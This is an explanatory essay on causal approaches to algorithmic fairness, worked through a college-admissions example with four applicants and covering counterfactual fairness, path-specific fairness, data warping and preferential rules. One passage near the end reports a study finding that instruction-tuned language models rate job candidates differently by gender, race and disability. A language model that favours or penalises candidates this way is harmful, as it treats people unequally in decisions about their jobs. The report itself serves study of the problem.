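If the college picks the applicants with the highest predictions, it admits Ann and Ben. On average, members of Q do 8 points worse than members of P. The direct effect accounts for 3 of these points, and the entrance score for the other 5 (half of 10).

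The next table shows how each kind of neutrality affects the predictions. For the row on unfair paths, we assume the college attributes 6 of the 10 points to poor schools and the other 4 to fewer hours of study, for which it holds applicants responsible.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real prediction | 77 | 74 | 70 | 67 | Ann, Ben |
| Drop the attribute | 76.85 | 72.95 | 71.65 | 67.75 | Ann, Ben |
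| Remove the direct effect | 77 | 74 | 73 | 70 | Ann, Ben |
| Remove unfair paths | 77 | 74 | 76 | 73 | Ann, Cara |
| Remove all effects | 77 | 74 | 78 | 75 | Cara, Ann |

### Why dropping the attribute fails

Dropping the attribute is easy to do and to check, but it does not even remove the direct effect. Suppose P and Q are equally large and U has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25. Entrance scores then have a variance of 50, half from U and half from the gap between the groups. Their covariance with final results is 32.5. Of this, 25 comes from the real influence of the score, and 7.5 is there because members of Q have lower scores and also lose 3 points on the course. A model that uses only scores therefore gives them a weight of 32.5/50 = 0.65, although their true weight is 0.5. Its formula is 28.75 + 0.65X.

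Low scores now count against applicants partly because they indicate membership of Q. The average gap between the groups is 6.5 points but would be 5 without the direct effect, so half of that effect remains. *Fair Clustering* (2023) describes the same mechanism, in which a direct bias continues in weaker form through a correlated feature. The model also exaggerates differences within each group. It puts Ann 3.9 points ahead of Ben, when the true difference is 3.

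Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) shows that it can be used as a test. Colorado's insurance regulator proposed such a test in a 2023 draft rule. An insurer would fit one model without the protected attribute and another with it, and any feature whose weight changed would be suspect. The entrance exam would fail, because its weight falls from 0.65 to 0.5. But if the tutors treated both groups alike, the weight would be 0.5 in both models and the exam would pass, despite the 10-point gap in scores. The test can detect that a feature is a proxy for the attribute, but not that the attribute has affected the feature.

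Dropping an attribute can even create unfairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) imagine a car insurer whose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by car colour alone, it will overcharge members of that race. If it also knows the driver's race, it can adjust for the group's preference for red cars and isolate the part of the preference that indicates aggressive driving.

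The same can happen at the college. Suppose the entrance exam is biased against Q by 10 points, but final results depend only on U, so that Y = 75 + U/2. Cara will then get 78, Ann 77, Dev 75 and Ben 74. A model that uses only scores gives them a weight of 0.25 and predicts 77.25 for Ann, 75.75 for Ben, 75.25 for Cara and 73.75 for Dev. Cara is the best applicant, but the college would turn her away because the model ignores ethnicity and ranks her third.

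*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment on real data from the Adult dataset, which researchers use to predict whether people have high incomes. Removing gender barely changed the models' accuracy or the disparity between men and women, probably because the models could reconstruct gender from the other features. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a name on a CV can reveal gender, and so can a combination of features such as someone's browsing history.

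An employer can delete names from CVs without losing useful information. At the college, though, the proxy is the entrance score, and without it nobody could tell the four applicants apart.

### Removing the direct effect

To remove the direct effect properly, the college has to keep ethnicity in the data while it fits the model. The model then learns the correct weights, 0.5 for the score and −3 for belonging to Q. When the college makes predictions, it treats everyone as a member of P in the second equation only. Cara and Dev each gain 3 points, and any two applicants with the same entrance score get the same prediction.

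This is attractive if one thinks the college should be responsible for its own conduct but not for that of the schools. The college should not hold the 3-point loss against applicants, because its own tutors cause it, but it is not responsible for the gap in entrance scores, which it did not cause.

But a rule can be plainly unjust even when the protected attribute has no direct effect on the decision. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) cites the Jim Crow laws in the American South, which made literacy a condition for voting while ethnic minorities had little access to education. Even if officials had applied the literacy test identically to everyone, race would have affected the right to vote through schooling. In the loan example of *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016), race also affects the decision through the applicant's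 zip code, so a bank that removed only the direct effect could still turn down everyone in a black neighbourhood.

### Removing every effect

The best-known definition that rules out indirect effects too is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced. A prediction is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. Formally, for a person with features x and attribute a, and for every other value a′ that the attribute could take,

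P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y. Ŷ is the prediction, and both sides use what the data reveal about this person's U. Checking the equation for Cara takes three steps:

1. Work out her U from the facts. She is in Q and scored 66, so U = 66 − 70 + 10 = 6.
2. Set A to 0 and keep U at 6.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on A. Her entrance score becomes 76 and her predicted result 78.

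The real prediction for Cara is 70, so it is not counterfactually fair. Comparing her with a member of P who scored 66 would also be a mistake, because that person has a U of −4 and so is not who Cara would have been in group P.

A prediction is certain to be counterfactually fair if it uses only things that the attribute does not influence. In the example this means U, and the formula 75 + U/2 gives the predictions in the last row of the table. The college does not observe U directly, but it can calculate it from the score and the applicant's group. In those terms the formula is

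X/2 + 40 + 5A

The real formula subtracts 3 points for belonging to Q, and this one adds 5. The college therefore has to use ethnicity explicitly to remove its influence. If it drops the ethnicity column instead, ethnicity still influences the result.

Counterfactual fairness does not require predictions to be accurate. A college that predicted 76 for everyone would satisfy it. *What Is Fairness?* adds a requirement of accuracy, measured in a fictitious world where the attribute has no effects. For counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues imagine Cara in group P and leave the world as it is, while in *What Is Fairness?* Bothmann, Peters and Bischl leave her in Q and imagine that belonging to Q makes no difference. Both approaches give her 78 in this example. Estimating the fictitious world from real data is a separate problem.

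Removing all effects lowers the total score in this world, because Cara's real result will still be about 70. Ann and Ben would score 151 between them, while Cara and Ann would score 147. Kusner and colleagues measured a similar loss, in predictive accuracy, using records of 21,790 American law students whose first-year grades they tried to predict. The typical error was 0.873 with all the data and 0.894 without race and sex. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. When the researchers changed students' race in simulated data, the predictions of the model without race and sex still shifted. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had hardly any effect on the students' earlier grades and test scores. These simulation results depend on the researchers' causal graph being correct.

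A more serious difficulty arises when an attribute affects people by different amounts. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) consider a college that knows only applicants' race and test scores. If an applicant with any given score might have had any other score as a member of the other group, counterfactual fairness requires her chance of admission to equal the average chance of all the people she might have been. For the applicant with the best chance, this is possible only if all those people have the same chance as she does. Every applicant must therefore have the same chance, so the college has to hold a lottery.

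This result does not apply to the four applicants, because everyone in Q loses exactly 10 points and the college can add them back. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such constant effects are the exception. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the lottery produced fewer graduates and admitted fewer students from the disadvantaged group than separate cut-offs for each group could have. Someone who values fairness for its own sake may accept fewer graduates, but it is harder to see why the disadvantaged group should accept a policy that admits fewer of its members. Some weaker versions of the definition, which compare people on only some of their features, avoid the lottery but usually still lead to fewer graduates and fewer disadvantaged students than separate cut-offs could.

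### Which consequences are a person's own?

Path-specific fairness lies between removing the attribute's direct effect and removing all its effects. It requires a prediction to stay the same when the attribute changes along the unfair paths only. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that this amounts to counterfactual fairness when every path is unfair. If only the direct path is unfair, it amounts to removing the direct effect.

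*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) does this by correcting the features that an unfair path has affected. The college would raise Cara's entrance score from 66 to 72 to allow for her poor school, and use the corrected score. An earlier method averaged over such features, and so lost the information they contain about the individual. At the college, it would give all four applicants the same prediction, apart from any effect of ethnicity that the college accepts as fair.

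Suppose the college judges k of the 10 points unfair. Cara's prediction is then 73 + k/2, while Ben's stays at 74. Cara takes his place once k is more than 2, and overtakes Ann once it is more than 8. Data might show how many points come from poor schools, but choosing k is a value judgement, like choosing the protected attributes. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) correctly calls the choice of paths "a domain specific issue", but the college still has to make that choice.

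The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but within departments the rates were roughly equal, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether women's choices excuse the gap. Kusner and colleagues judge it acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of department, whatever cultural background lay behind that choice. Chiappa and Gillam also say that a gap that arises this way is not unfair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, see the association of mathematics with men as the very problem that anti-discrimination efforts should address.

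A common principle holds that people should answer for their choices but not for their circumstances. Under this principle, Cara is clearly not responsible for her school. She seems responsible for studying less, unless members of Q study less because more of them have to work after school. The economist John Roemer argues that a group's typical level of effort is itself a circumstance, since nobody chooses which group to be born into. He would therefore judge Cara's effort by comparing her with other members of Q. The whole 10-point gap would then be unfair, and the principle would lead to removing all effects. A critic can reply that this excuses too much. If Dev could easily have studied longer and preferred not to, it is odd to give him extra points because many others in his group did the same.

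Another principle is relevance to the course, which can conflict with responsibility. In an example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, an admissions committee accepts the influence of race on how well prepared applicants are, but not its influence on test scores through access to test coaching or cultural bias in the test. By this standard, the effect of Cara's school should count if it left her less able to follow the course, but not if it only left her less practised at exams. If her school never taught her calculus, she is not to blame for not knowing it, but she will struggle in a course that presupposes it.

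The choice also determines who has a legitimate complaint. If the college admits Cara, Ben can object that he scored 68 and she scored 66. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness seem to conflict in such cases only because people don't state their assumptions about where the unfairness comes from. Ben is better qualified if the scores reflect what the applicants themselves achieved, but Cara is better qualified if her school lowered her score by 6 points. Both judgments apply the principle that equally able people deserve equal treatment. Binns seems right about the principle, but Ben might fairly ask why he should lose his place because the government neglected some schools.

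Someone also has to decide how to treat causal paths that nobody has examined. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues describe two defaults in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). A sceptic treats every path from the attribute to the decision as suspect unless it runs through a "resolving variable", a feature whose dependence on the attribute people accept as non-discriminatory. From the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a feature someone has labelled a proxy. The sceptical default will tend to remove more effects, since few models come with a justification for every feature.

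Bothmann, Peters and Bischl would remove all effects of the attribute, and they argue that many current laws do not distinguish between paths. The law does accept justifications for indirect discrimination, however, which weakens their argument. *SPARC* (2024) calls the removal of all effects "overly restrictive" where an attribute has a legitimate influence on the outcome. But the two sides disagree about whether the influence is legitimate. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl acknowledge this when they describe the attribution of responsibility as a matter for social negotiation. Removing all effects means deciding that society should bear all the consequences of the attribute, which is as much a value judgement as judging each path separately.

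### Is race or sex a cause at all?

Apart from dropping the column, every kind of neutrality described here treats the attribute as a cause that one can separate from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is a mistake about what race and sex are. In outline:

1. A causal graph assumes modularity, which means that each arrow is a separate mechanism. One can change one arrow and leave the other arrows, and the meaning of every feature, as they were.
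2. Many supposed effects of sex, such as who studies mathematics, are part of what sex is as a social status.
3. Changing one of these "effects" therefore changes what it means to be a woman or a man, and perhaps how others treat them.
4. So a graph cannot separate sex from its effects, or its direct effect from its indirect ones.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the second step with religion. Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection help make Catholicism the religion it is, rather than being effects of it in the way that a broken window is the effect of a thrown stone. A modular graph would allow all Catholics to attend a synagogue on Saturdays while "Catholic" kept its present meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, because their claim is about the category.

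The argument that sex works the same way starts from what makes discrimination wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it lacks the special wrong of sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social meaning. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and treated as unsuited to it, rejecting them would become discrimination in the full sense. The supposed effects of sex therefore make its "direct effect" objectionable, and an analyst who imagines them away is left with something like the original earlobe case, which lacks that special wrong.

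The objection most damages methods that split the college's 8-point gap into 3 direct points and 5 indirect ones. If poor schools are part of what it means to belong to Q, tutors who expect less of Q's members may be responding to the same social fact that lowered those members' entrance scores. Removing all effects does not depend on that split, but it does require imagining a world in which belonging to Q makes no difference to anyone's prospects. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, Q would hardly be the same group in that world. A supporter of removing all effects could accept this and still use that world as a standard for judging ours.

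Kusner and colleagues defended treating race and sex as causes before Hu and Kohler-Hausmann wrote. They regard "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, researchers can put different names on otherwise identical job applications. Nilforoshan and colleagues likewise suggest that researchers can sometimes study a change in the race that a decision-maker perceives. Such an experiment is clear, but it covers only what happens after someone sees the name. It could show whether tutors treat Q's members worse, but not how growing up in Q affected Cara's entrance score. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also think most interpretations of such experiments make the same mistake, because a name influences an employer through everything it suggests about a group's place in society.

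Another reply is to leave race or sex unchanged. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, change only the features and outcomes that the attribute influences. Cara would stay in Q, but her entrance score would become 76, the score that has the same rank among members of P as hers has among members of Q. This answers the objection that nobody can intervene on ethnicity. It is a weaker answer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object that the features and the category are not separate things.

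One could also doubt how far the second step extends. If a government rebuilt Q's schools and exam scores rose, most people would say that Q's members were better educated, not that a different ethnic group had replaced them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann offer no test for which features make up a category and which result from it, and they leave a full defence of their view of social groups to other work. Some effects may therefore be separable enough from the category for a causal graph to be useful, particularly when a college adjusts a few predictions without changing society.

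If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, though, the college cannot justify using the entrance exam merely by saying that ethnicity affects the scores indirectly. It would have to explain why it is fair to hold low scores against Q's members, given what belonging to Q means in that society. They accept that this requires a moral theory as well as an account of the group.

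## Predicting as if the attribute had no effects

A college that wants to remove every effect of ethnicity from its predictions has no suitable records to learn from, because all its past applicants lived in a world where ethnicity had effects. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl propose using a causal graph to describe a world where ethnicity has no effects, which they call the FiND ("fictitious, normatively desired") world. They would then alter the real records to resemble records from that world.

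### Two ways to misjudge an applicant

If society protects no attribute, the w in the formula t = s(w) from *What Is Fairness?* is π, an applicant's actual probability of repaying given everything about her, including things the bank never records. The paper calls treatment descriptively unfair when a wrong estimate of π leads the bank to treat equals unequally. No model estimates every π exactly, so in practice someone has to decide how large an error is tolerable.

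If society protects sex, w becomes ψ, the probability that the applicant would repay in the FiND world, where sex has no direct or indirect causal effect on repayment. If π and ψ differ, a bank that relies on π treats people in a normatively unfair way, however accurately it estimates π.

Suppose a bank lends to applicants whose predicted probability is above 0.9. Because employers underpay women, one applicant has a π of 0.82, while her ψ is 0.92. A perfect model of the real world predicts 0.82 for her, so the bank refuses her. The refusal involves no descriptive error, but it is normatively unfair. If the bank switches to FiND predictions and its new model predicts 0.88, it refuses her again, this time because the model underestimates ψ.

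The FiND world's graph omits every arrow that starts at the protected attribute and eventually leads to the outcome. In this world, the applicant is still a woman, and sex can still affect height if height has no influence on repayment. Income still affects repayment, so low earners of either sex still get lower scores. The FiND world removes only the inequalities that come from protected attributes.

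This is the strong reading of PA-neutrality, and the main definition makes no exception for paths that people consider fair. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) mentions that Bothmann, Peters and Bischl also offer an adjusted definition for cases where society accepts some paths. Anyone who uses the adjusted definition has to judge each path, as in path-specific fairness.

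### Moving people to the same rank

Warping means altering real data to approximate the FiND world. Many alterations would delete the same arrows, and Bothmann and colleagues recommend one they call rank-preserving interventional distributions. They illustrate it with the German Credit data. In their graph, sex influences how much credit people ask for, whether they have small savings, and whether they are a good or bad risk. Age also influences all three, but sex does not influence age.

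With men as the reference group, the method changes a woman's record in four steps:

1. Find the rank of her credit amount among women of her age. Suppose she is at the 5% point, so that 5% of them ask for the same amount or less.
2. Replace her amount with the one at the 5% point among men of her age.
3. Treat her savings the same way.
4. Find the rank of her outcome among women with her age, amount and savings. Replace it with the outcome at that rank among men of her age who have her new amount and savings.

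In symbols, the first two steps turn her amount x into a new amount x̃ that satisfies

P(amount ≤ x̃ | man, her age) = P(amount ≤ x | woman, her age)

The men's records stay as they are. The bank then trains an ordinary model on the warped records, aiming only for good predictions and adding no fairness measure such as demographic parity. When another woman applies, the bank warps her amount and savings before it calculates her score, so it needs to know her sex.

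Ranks matter because a group's disadvantage may differ between its richer and poorer members. Suppose a bank also uses income, and people of a certain age earn the following:

| Rank within own sex | Women's income | Men's income | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14,000 | 15,000 | +1,000 |
| 50% | 28,000 | 34,000 | +6,000 |
| 95% | 60,000 | 90,000 | +30,000 |

Adding 6,000 to every woman's income would close the gap for middle earners, but it would be too much for the lowest earners and far too little for the highest.

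The method assumes that a woman at the 5th percentile among women would be at the 5th percentile among everyone in the FiND world. Nobody can check this for a particular woman, because nobody can observe what she would have earned there. Bothmann and colleagues accept that individual effects are unknowable and call their aim "quasi-individual" fairness.

The assumption seems least plausible where discrimination hurts some members of a group more than others. Suppose two women would both earn 40,000 in the FiND world. In the real world, one earns 38,000 from a fair employer and the other earns 25,000 from a prejudiced one. Warping raises both incomes but keeps the second woman's well below the first's, although the two should be equal. It removes the gap between women and men but not the differences that prejudice has caused among women.

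Yes-or-no features are also hard to adjust, because many people share the same rank. If 40% of women and 30% of men have small savings, a quarter of the women with small savings have to change category, and their ranks do not determine which ones. The same problem affects the outcome if the records show only whether each person repaid.

### A defendant with 23 prior offences

*What Is Fairness?* illustrates its approach with experiments on the COMPAS data. In a hypothetical case, warping the data to remove the effects of ethnicity could turn a black defendant's 23 prior offences into 15 and lower his predicted risk of reoffending from 0.83 to 0.30.

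Warping could also raise the predicted risk of some people in a disadvantaged group. Two groups' distributions can cross, so the value at the same rank in the reference group can be worse than a person's own value for some people and better for others. Some increases could be noise, since the real and the warped predictions come from different models trained on different records.

Even if the estimate were perfect, the correction to the man's record could mean different things. If police patrolled his neighbourhood more heavily and recorded offences that they would have missed elsewhere, his record exaggerates his past, and warping may bring the prediction closer to the truth. But if poverty and exclusion instead led him to commit more crimes, his real risk may well be 0.83, and a judge who relied on 0.30 would underestimate the danger to other people. A graph with an arrow from ethnicity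 to prior offences fits both explanations, and warping treats them identically.

### One person's loss

A bank can also leave its decisions alone and use the warped world to find out whom an attribute has harmed. *Privilege Scores* defines a person's score as

δ = π − ψ

where π and ψ are now the probabilities one can calculate from her features in each world. A negative score means that the attribute counts against her.

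In a fictional example, a bank gives Amina a repayment probability of 0.30 and rejects her mortgage application. Without the effects of gender, the probability would be 0.97, so her score, the difference between the two, is −0.67. Repeating the whole calculation on many random samples from the training data shows how far this score could be due to chance, and gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to −0.55.

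Bothmann, Boustani and their co-authors then split the difference between Amina's real-world and warped-world scores into two parts. The first is how much the real-world model's prediction changes when one warps her features, and it can be divided further between her degree and her job. The second is the remaining difference between the two models' predictions when both use her warped features. The bank might argue that her career path justifies a lower score, but that would address only the first part. In the example the second part is clearly negative too, which suggests that gender also affects her score in other ways.

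This would be useful evidence in a complaint because it separates how much career choices explain from the disputed question of whether they should count. But the confidence interval can be misleading. If the bank and Amina use the wrong causal graph, the same error affects every sample, and the interval may be narrow around a wrong number.

### Do the trade-offs disappear?

Measures of group fairness usually conflict with one another, and satisfying one of them often makes a model less accurate. Leininger and colleagues argue that both conflicts disappear in the FiND world. Their argument about the measures runs as follows:

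1. In the FiND world, the protected attribute affects neither the outcome nor the features that predict it.
2. The outcome and these features are therefore statistically independent of the attribute, which means that base rates are equal.
3. A model that uses only these features gives each group the same distribution of predictions, which satisfies demographic parity.
4. Predictions and outcomes also go together in the same way in each group, which satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity.

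The second step requires the extra assumption that the attribute is linked to the outcome only through its own effects. Suppose an ethnic group is younger than average because many of its members arrived recently as students, and young people repay less often. If the graph does not treat age as an effect of ethnicity, warping does not change anyone's age, and the groups' base rates still differ. Leininger and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the attribute and the other features have no common cause.

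Given that assumption, the argument is valid, but it does not overturn the impossibility theorem. The theorem does not apply when base rates are equal, and in the FiND world they are equal by construction, as Leininger and colleagues acknowledge. The important question is what happens when a bank uses FiND predictions in the real world, where base rates still differ.

In the earlier example, 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 50 of 100 in group B. If ethnicity explains the whole difference and A is the reference group, 80 people in each group would repay in the FiND world. The bank's model approves 76 in each group, 95% of whom repay in that world, and all three measures agree. But only 50 people in group B will repay in the real world. At most 66% of the approved applicants in B will therefore repay, compared with 95% in A, so predictive parity fails.

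Leininger and colleagues point out that an accuracy score calculated from biased data is also biased, so one should measure accuracy on unbiased data instead. They tested this by training models under an increasingly strict fairness constraint. On warped data, the models were already fair, and tightening the constraint did not reduce their predictive performance. The result held in simulations and in records of American mortgage applications.

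The simulations are the better evidence, because the researchers knew the true FiND world and could compare the warped data with it. For the mortgage data, the test shows that warping removed the link between the attribute and the outcome, but not that it did so correctly. Randomly shuffling the ethnicity column would also give equal base rates and no loss of accuracy.

Leininger and colleagues write that equal base rates are justified if the observed differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. These two causes affect a lender differently. If clerks recorded late payments more strictly for women, the records were wrong, and adjusting for this correctly makes predictions both fairer and more accurate, with no trade-off between the two. But if past discrimination left people poorer, they really do default more often.

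Lending according to ψ can lose the bank money. If the bank gains 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default, it expects to gain 200 from the applicant with a π of 0.82 and a ψ of 0.92 when it uses ψ. If her real probability of repaying is 0.82, it should expect to lose 800. The loss may be worth accepting, and one could argue that the state or her employer should pay it, but someone must bear it even if ψ is accurate for a world in which the attribute had no effects.

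### Which graph?

Everything so far depends on the causal graph. Bothmann and colleagues assume that their graphs are correct and concede this may be "optimistic (and untestable)". They drew the graph for the German Credit data only as an illustration, without evidence that it was correct. Their method also requires data on every common cause of the outcome and the features that the attribute affects.

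A single arrow in the causal graph, from ethnicity to region, can make a large difference to the college's predictions. Members of group Q score 10 points lower in the entrance exam. Suppose this is entirely because most of them live in a region with poor schools. If they live there because landlords elsewhere refuse to rent to them, ethnicity affects the scores through region, and the FiND predictions are 78 for Cara and 75 for Dev. If they live there because their families have farmed there for centuries, the college may decide that region is not an effect of ethnicity. It then corrects only for the tutors' unequal help, and the predictions are 73 for Cara and 70 for Dev.

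Ann and Ben stay at 77 and 74, so with two places the college admits Cara and Ann under the first graph but Ann and Ben under the second. The applicants' ethnicity, region, scores and results could be the same under both graphs, so more exam scores would not settle why people live where they do, though historical research might.

A sensible precaution is to run the method with every graph that informed people find plausible. Here Ann gets a place whichever graph is used, so the college only has to argue about Ben and Cara. With dozens of features, there would be far more graphs, and their predictions might agree about very few people.

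### Which group is the standard?

Someone also has to choose the reference group. Bothmann and colleagues used men in their main example, but they consider women, or something between the two, equally valid because each choice removes the effect of sex. In their experiments, switching the reference group between men and women mainly moved everyone's predictions up or down together.

Whether that shift changes any decisions depends on the treatment function. The table shows the college's predictions with different reference groups, and whom it would admit if it accepted everyone with a prediction above 72.

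| Reference group | Ann (P) | Ben (P) | Cara (Q) | Dev (Q) | Above 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real prediction) | 77 | 74 | 70 | 67 | Ann, Ben |
| P | 77 | 74 | 78 | 75 | Everyone |
| Q | 69 | 66 | 70 | 67 | No one |
| Halfway between P and Q | 73 | 70 | 74 | 71 | Ann, Cara |

If the college admits the top two applicants, it chooses Cara and Ann whichever of the three reference groups it uses, because the ranking stays the same. If it uses a fixed cut-off instead, it admits four people, two or none, depending on the reference group.

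The obvious choice is P, the group that suffers no discrimination, since the FiND world is supposed to have none. This works if P's results would be the same in that world. But if P's members do well partly because they occupy most of the places at good schools, they would have to share those places in a fair world, and their scores would probably fall. A level between the two groups' results would then be more realistic. Where exactly it should lie is partly a factual question, but no existing data describe such a world.

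The college could also move the cut-off along with the reference group. A cut-off of 64 with Q as the reference admits the same people as 72 with P. This is reasonable if the cut-off was only meant to limit numbers. It is less satisfactory if 72 is the mark students need to pass the course, because Cara's expected result is still 70 whichever reference group the college uses.

### When a high score brings help

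In the loan and college examples, a disadvantage lowers the prediction and a low prediction leads to worse treatment, so correcting the prediction helps the people who suffered the disadvantage. Some decisions work the other way round.

Suppose a clinic offers preventive care to everyone whose risk of a certain illness is above 25%. Members of an ethnic minority have a risk of 30%, because many of them live near busy roads and do hard physical work. Without these effects of ethnicity, their risk would be 20%, the same as everyone else's. If the clinic warps its data with the majority as the reference group, it predicts a risk of 20% for them and doesn't offer them care, even though their actual risk is still 30%.

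Choosing the minority as the reference group would not solve this. Everyone's predicted risk would then be 30%, and the clinic would have to treat the whole population. If it had too few places for everyone, it would have no reason to prefer the minority, whose members need the care more.

A supporter of the FiND world can reply that the clinic has chosen the wrong w. Care should depend on actual need, so the clinic should count ethnicity's effects on health and use the real probability. This seems right, and it fits the view that a society protects attributes only for a given kind of decision. But the data may still need correcting. If doctors often overlook the illness in minority patients, a model trained on their diagnoses might estimate the risk at 22% when it is really 30%. The clinic should correct for that effect of ethnicity and keep the effects of roads and work.

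The adjusted definition allows this because it accepts some paths. The clinic would remove the path through diagnosis and keep the one through living conditions. A bank with the same graph might want to remove both if illness makes people less able to repay. A causal graph therefore isn't enough to decide which paths to remove, because it doesn't show whether a high prediction helps or harms the person.

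Courts may face both situations with a single score. Lowering the defendant's predicted risk from 0.83 to 0.30 would help him if a judge used the score to decide whether to detain him. If the court also used the score to allocate places in a drug treatment programme, the same correction could keep him from getting a place.

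## Compensating for an attribute: the case for and against

A college that removes every effect of ethnicity from its predictions has gone as far as it can while staying neutral. To do more for a disadvantaged group, it has to adopt PA-focus and deliberately prefer that group's members.

*What Is Fairness?* defines the difference in terms of worthiness. Under PA-neutrality, belonging to group Q must not lower an applicant's worthiness. Under PA-focus, belonging to Q is a reason to rate it higher. If w is an applicant's worthiness without any effects of ethnicity, a simple form of PA-focus gives each member of Q

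w′ = w + b

where b is a positive number, and leaves everyone else at w. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl leave the formal treatment of PA-focus to future work, so the size of b and its justification remain open.

*Privilege Scores* is the closest attempt since. In a fictional example, a law school rejects Bell, a woman of colour, because her predicted chance of finishing the degree is low. She replies that her chance would be 20 percentage points higher in a world without racism and sexism, with a 99% confidence interval from 13 to 30 points. The school then admits her because this measured loss exceeds a threshold it has set, and not merely because of her race and sex. But someone still has to choose the threshold. An applicant whose chance fell from 0.95 to 0.75 has the same score as one whose chance fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and it is unclear that both should get a place.

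PA-focus has to be deliberate, because a system can favour a group without anyone intending it to. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared how language models treat otherwise identical job candidates. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average ratio of treatment, where 1 means no difference, was about 1.13 in favour of women and 1.08 in favour of black candidates, but 0.94 for disabled candidates. An employer who adopts such a model may favour women and penalise disabled people without choosing to do either.

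### Four ways to prefer someone

Suppose the college from the earlier example has already removed all the effects of ethnicity. Cara now has a score of 78, Ann 77, Dev 75 and Ben 74. Cara and Dev belong to Q, and the college has two places. It could give members of Q a bonus, set a separate cut-off for each group, reserve a share of the places for Q, or break ties in Q's favour.

| Rule | Admitted |
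|---|---|
| No preference | Cara, Ann |
| 3 extra points for Q | Cara, Dev |
| Cut-off of 78 for P and 75 for Q | Cara, Dev |
| One place reserved for Q, as a minimum | Cara, Ann |
| One place reserved for Q, filled after the open place | Cara, Dev |
| Q wins ties within 2 points | Cara, Dev |

The bonus and the separate cut-offs are the same rule. Adding 3 points to Q's scores and admitting everyone at 78 or above has the same result as requiring 78 from P and 75 from Q. A tie-break that favors Q when scores are within 2 points is also a 2-point bonus, with exact ties going to Q. It is milder than another bonus only if its margin is smaller.

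How small the margin should be depends partly on how accurate the predictions are. *The Neutrality Fallacy* asks whether a woman with a score of 0.90 counts as equally qualified as a man with 0.92, and warns that such precise numbers conceal uncertainty. If the college's predictions are typically wrong by 5 points, the 2 points between Ann and Dev are weak evidence that Ann would do better. But if the scores are right on average, the higher scorers across hundreds of such pairs would still do about 2 points better on average, so choosing the lower scorers would reduce average performance even if the college called the pairs "ties".

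The effect of a reserved place depends on whether applicants who would have got in anyway count towards the reserve. If the reserve is a minimum, Cara fills it, although she would have got in without it, and Ann takes the other place. If the college fills the open place first, Cara takes that one and the reserved place goes to Dev. A college using either method could truthfully say that it reserves half its places for Q. Unlike a bonus, a reserve also does not depend on the size of the gap between applicants' scores. If Dev's score were 55, a 3-point bonus would not get him in, but the second kind of reserve still would.

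Two rules that admit the same people may need different justifications. A bonus implies that belonging to Q makes an applicant worthier of a place. Separate cut-offs don't change how worthy anyone is judged to be, but they do change the treatment function, so the college has to justify treating equally worthy people unequally.

College applicants may not know that a preference exists. *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses* (2026) describes a score of 2 × test + SAT, with 5 extra points for underprivileged candidates, and looks for formulas like this that reproduce a given ranking. An outsider with the ranking and the applicants' data could check whether a group bonus would explain the order. Finding a bonus that fits would not prove that the college used one, since a different formula might produce the same order.

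### Repair, and who pays for it

The most familiar argument for preference is that it repairs past wrongs:

1. The college, or the state that runs it, wrongly excluded members of Q.
2. Whoever wrongs people owes them repair, and an institution keeps its debts when its staff change.
3. Today's members of Q still bear some of the loss.
4. Places at the college are a suitable form of repair.
5. Therefore, the college should prefer members of Q.

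One could object that the no-effects scores already address the third premise. Cara's score rose from 70 to 78 because the college removed the negative effect of her ethnicity, so adding a bonus would compensate her twice. This objection is good if the loss consists only of lower scores. But past exclusion may also have left Q's members with less wealth or fewer useful contacts, and correcting their scores does not make up for that.

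Neutral rules may also fail to close the gap over time. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) cites a 1977 model by the economist Glenn Loury in which differences between two groups can persist even if decision-makers stop discriminating. If parents pass their disadvantages on to their children, a neutral rule may repeat the old inequality in each generation. This supports preference only if other measures, such as better schools for Q's children, would not break the pattern.

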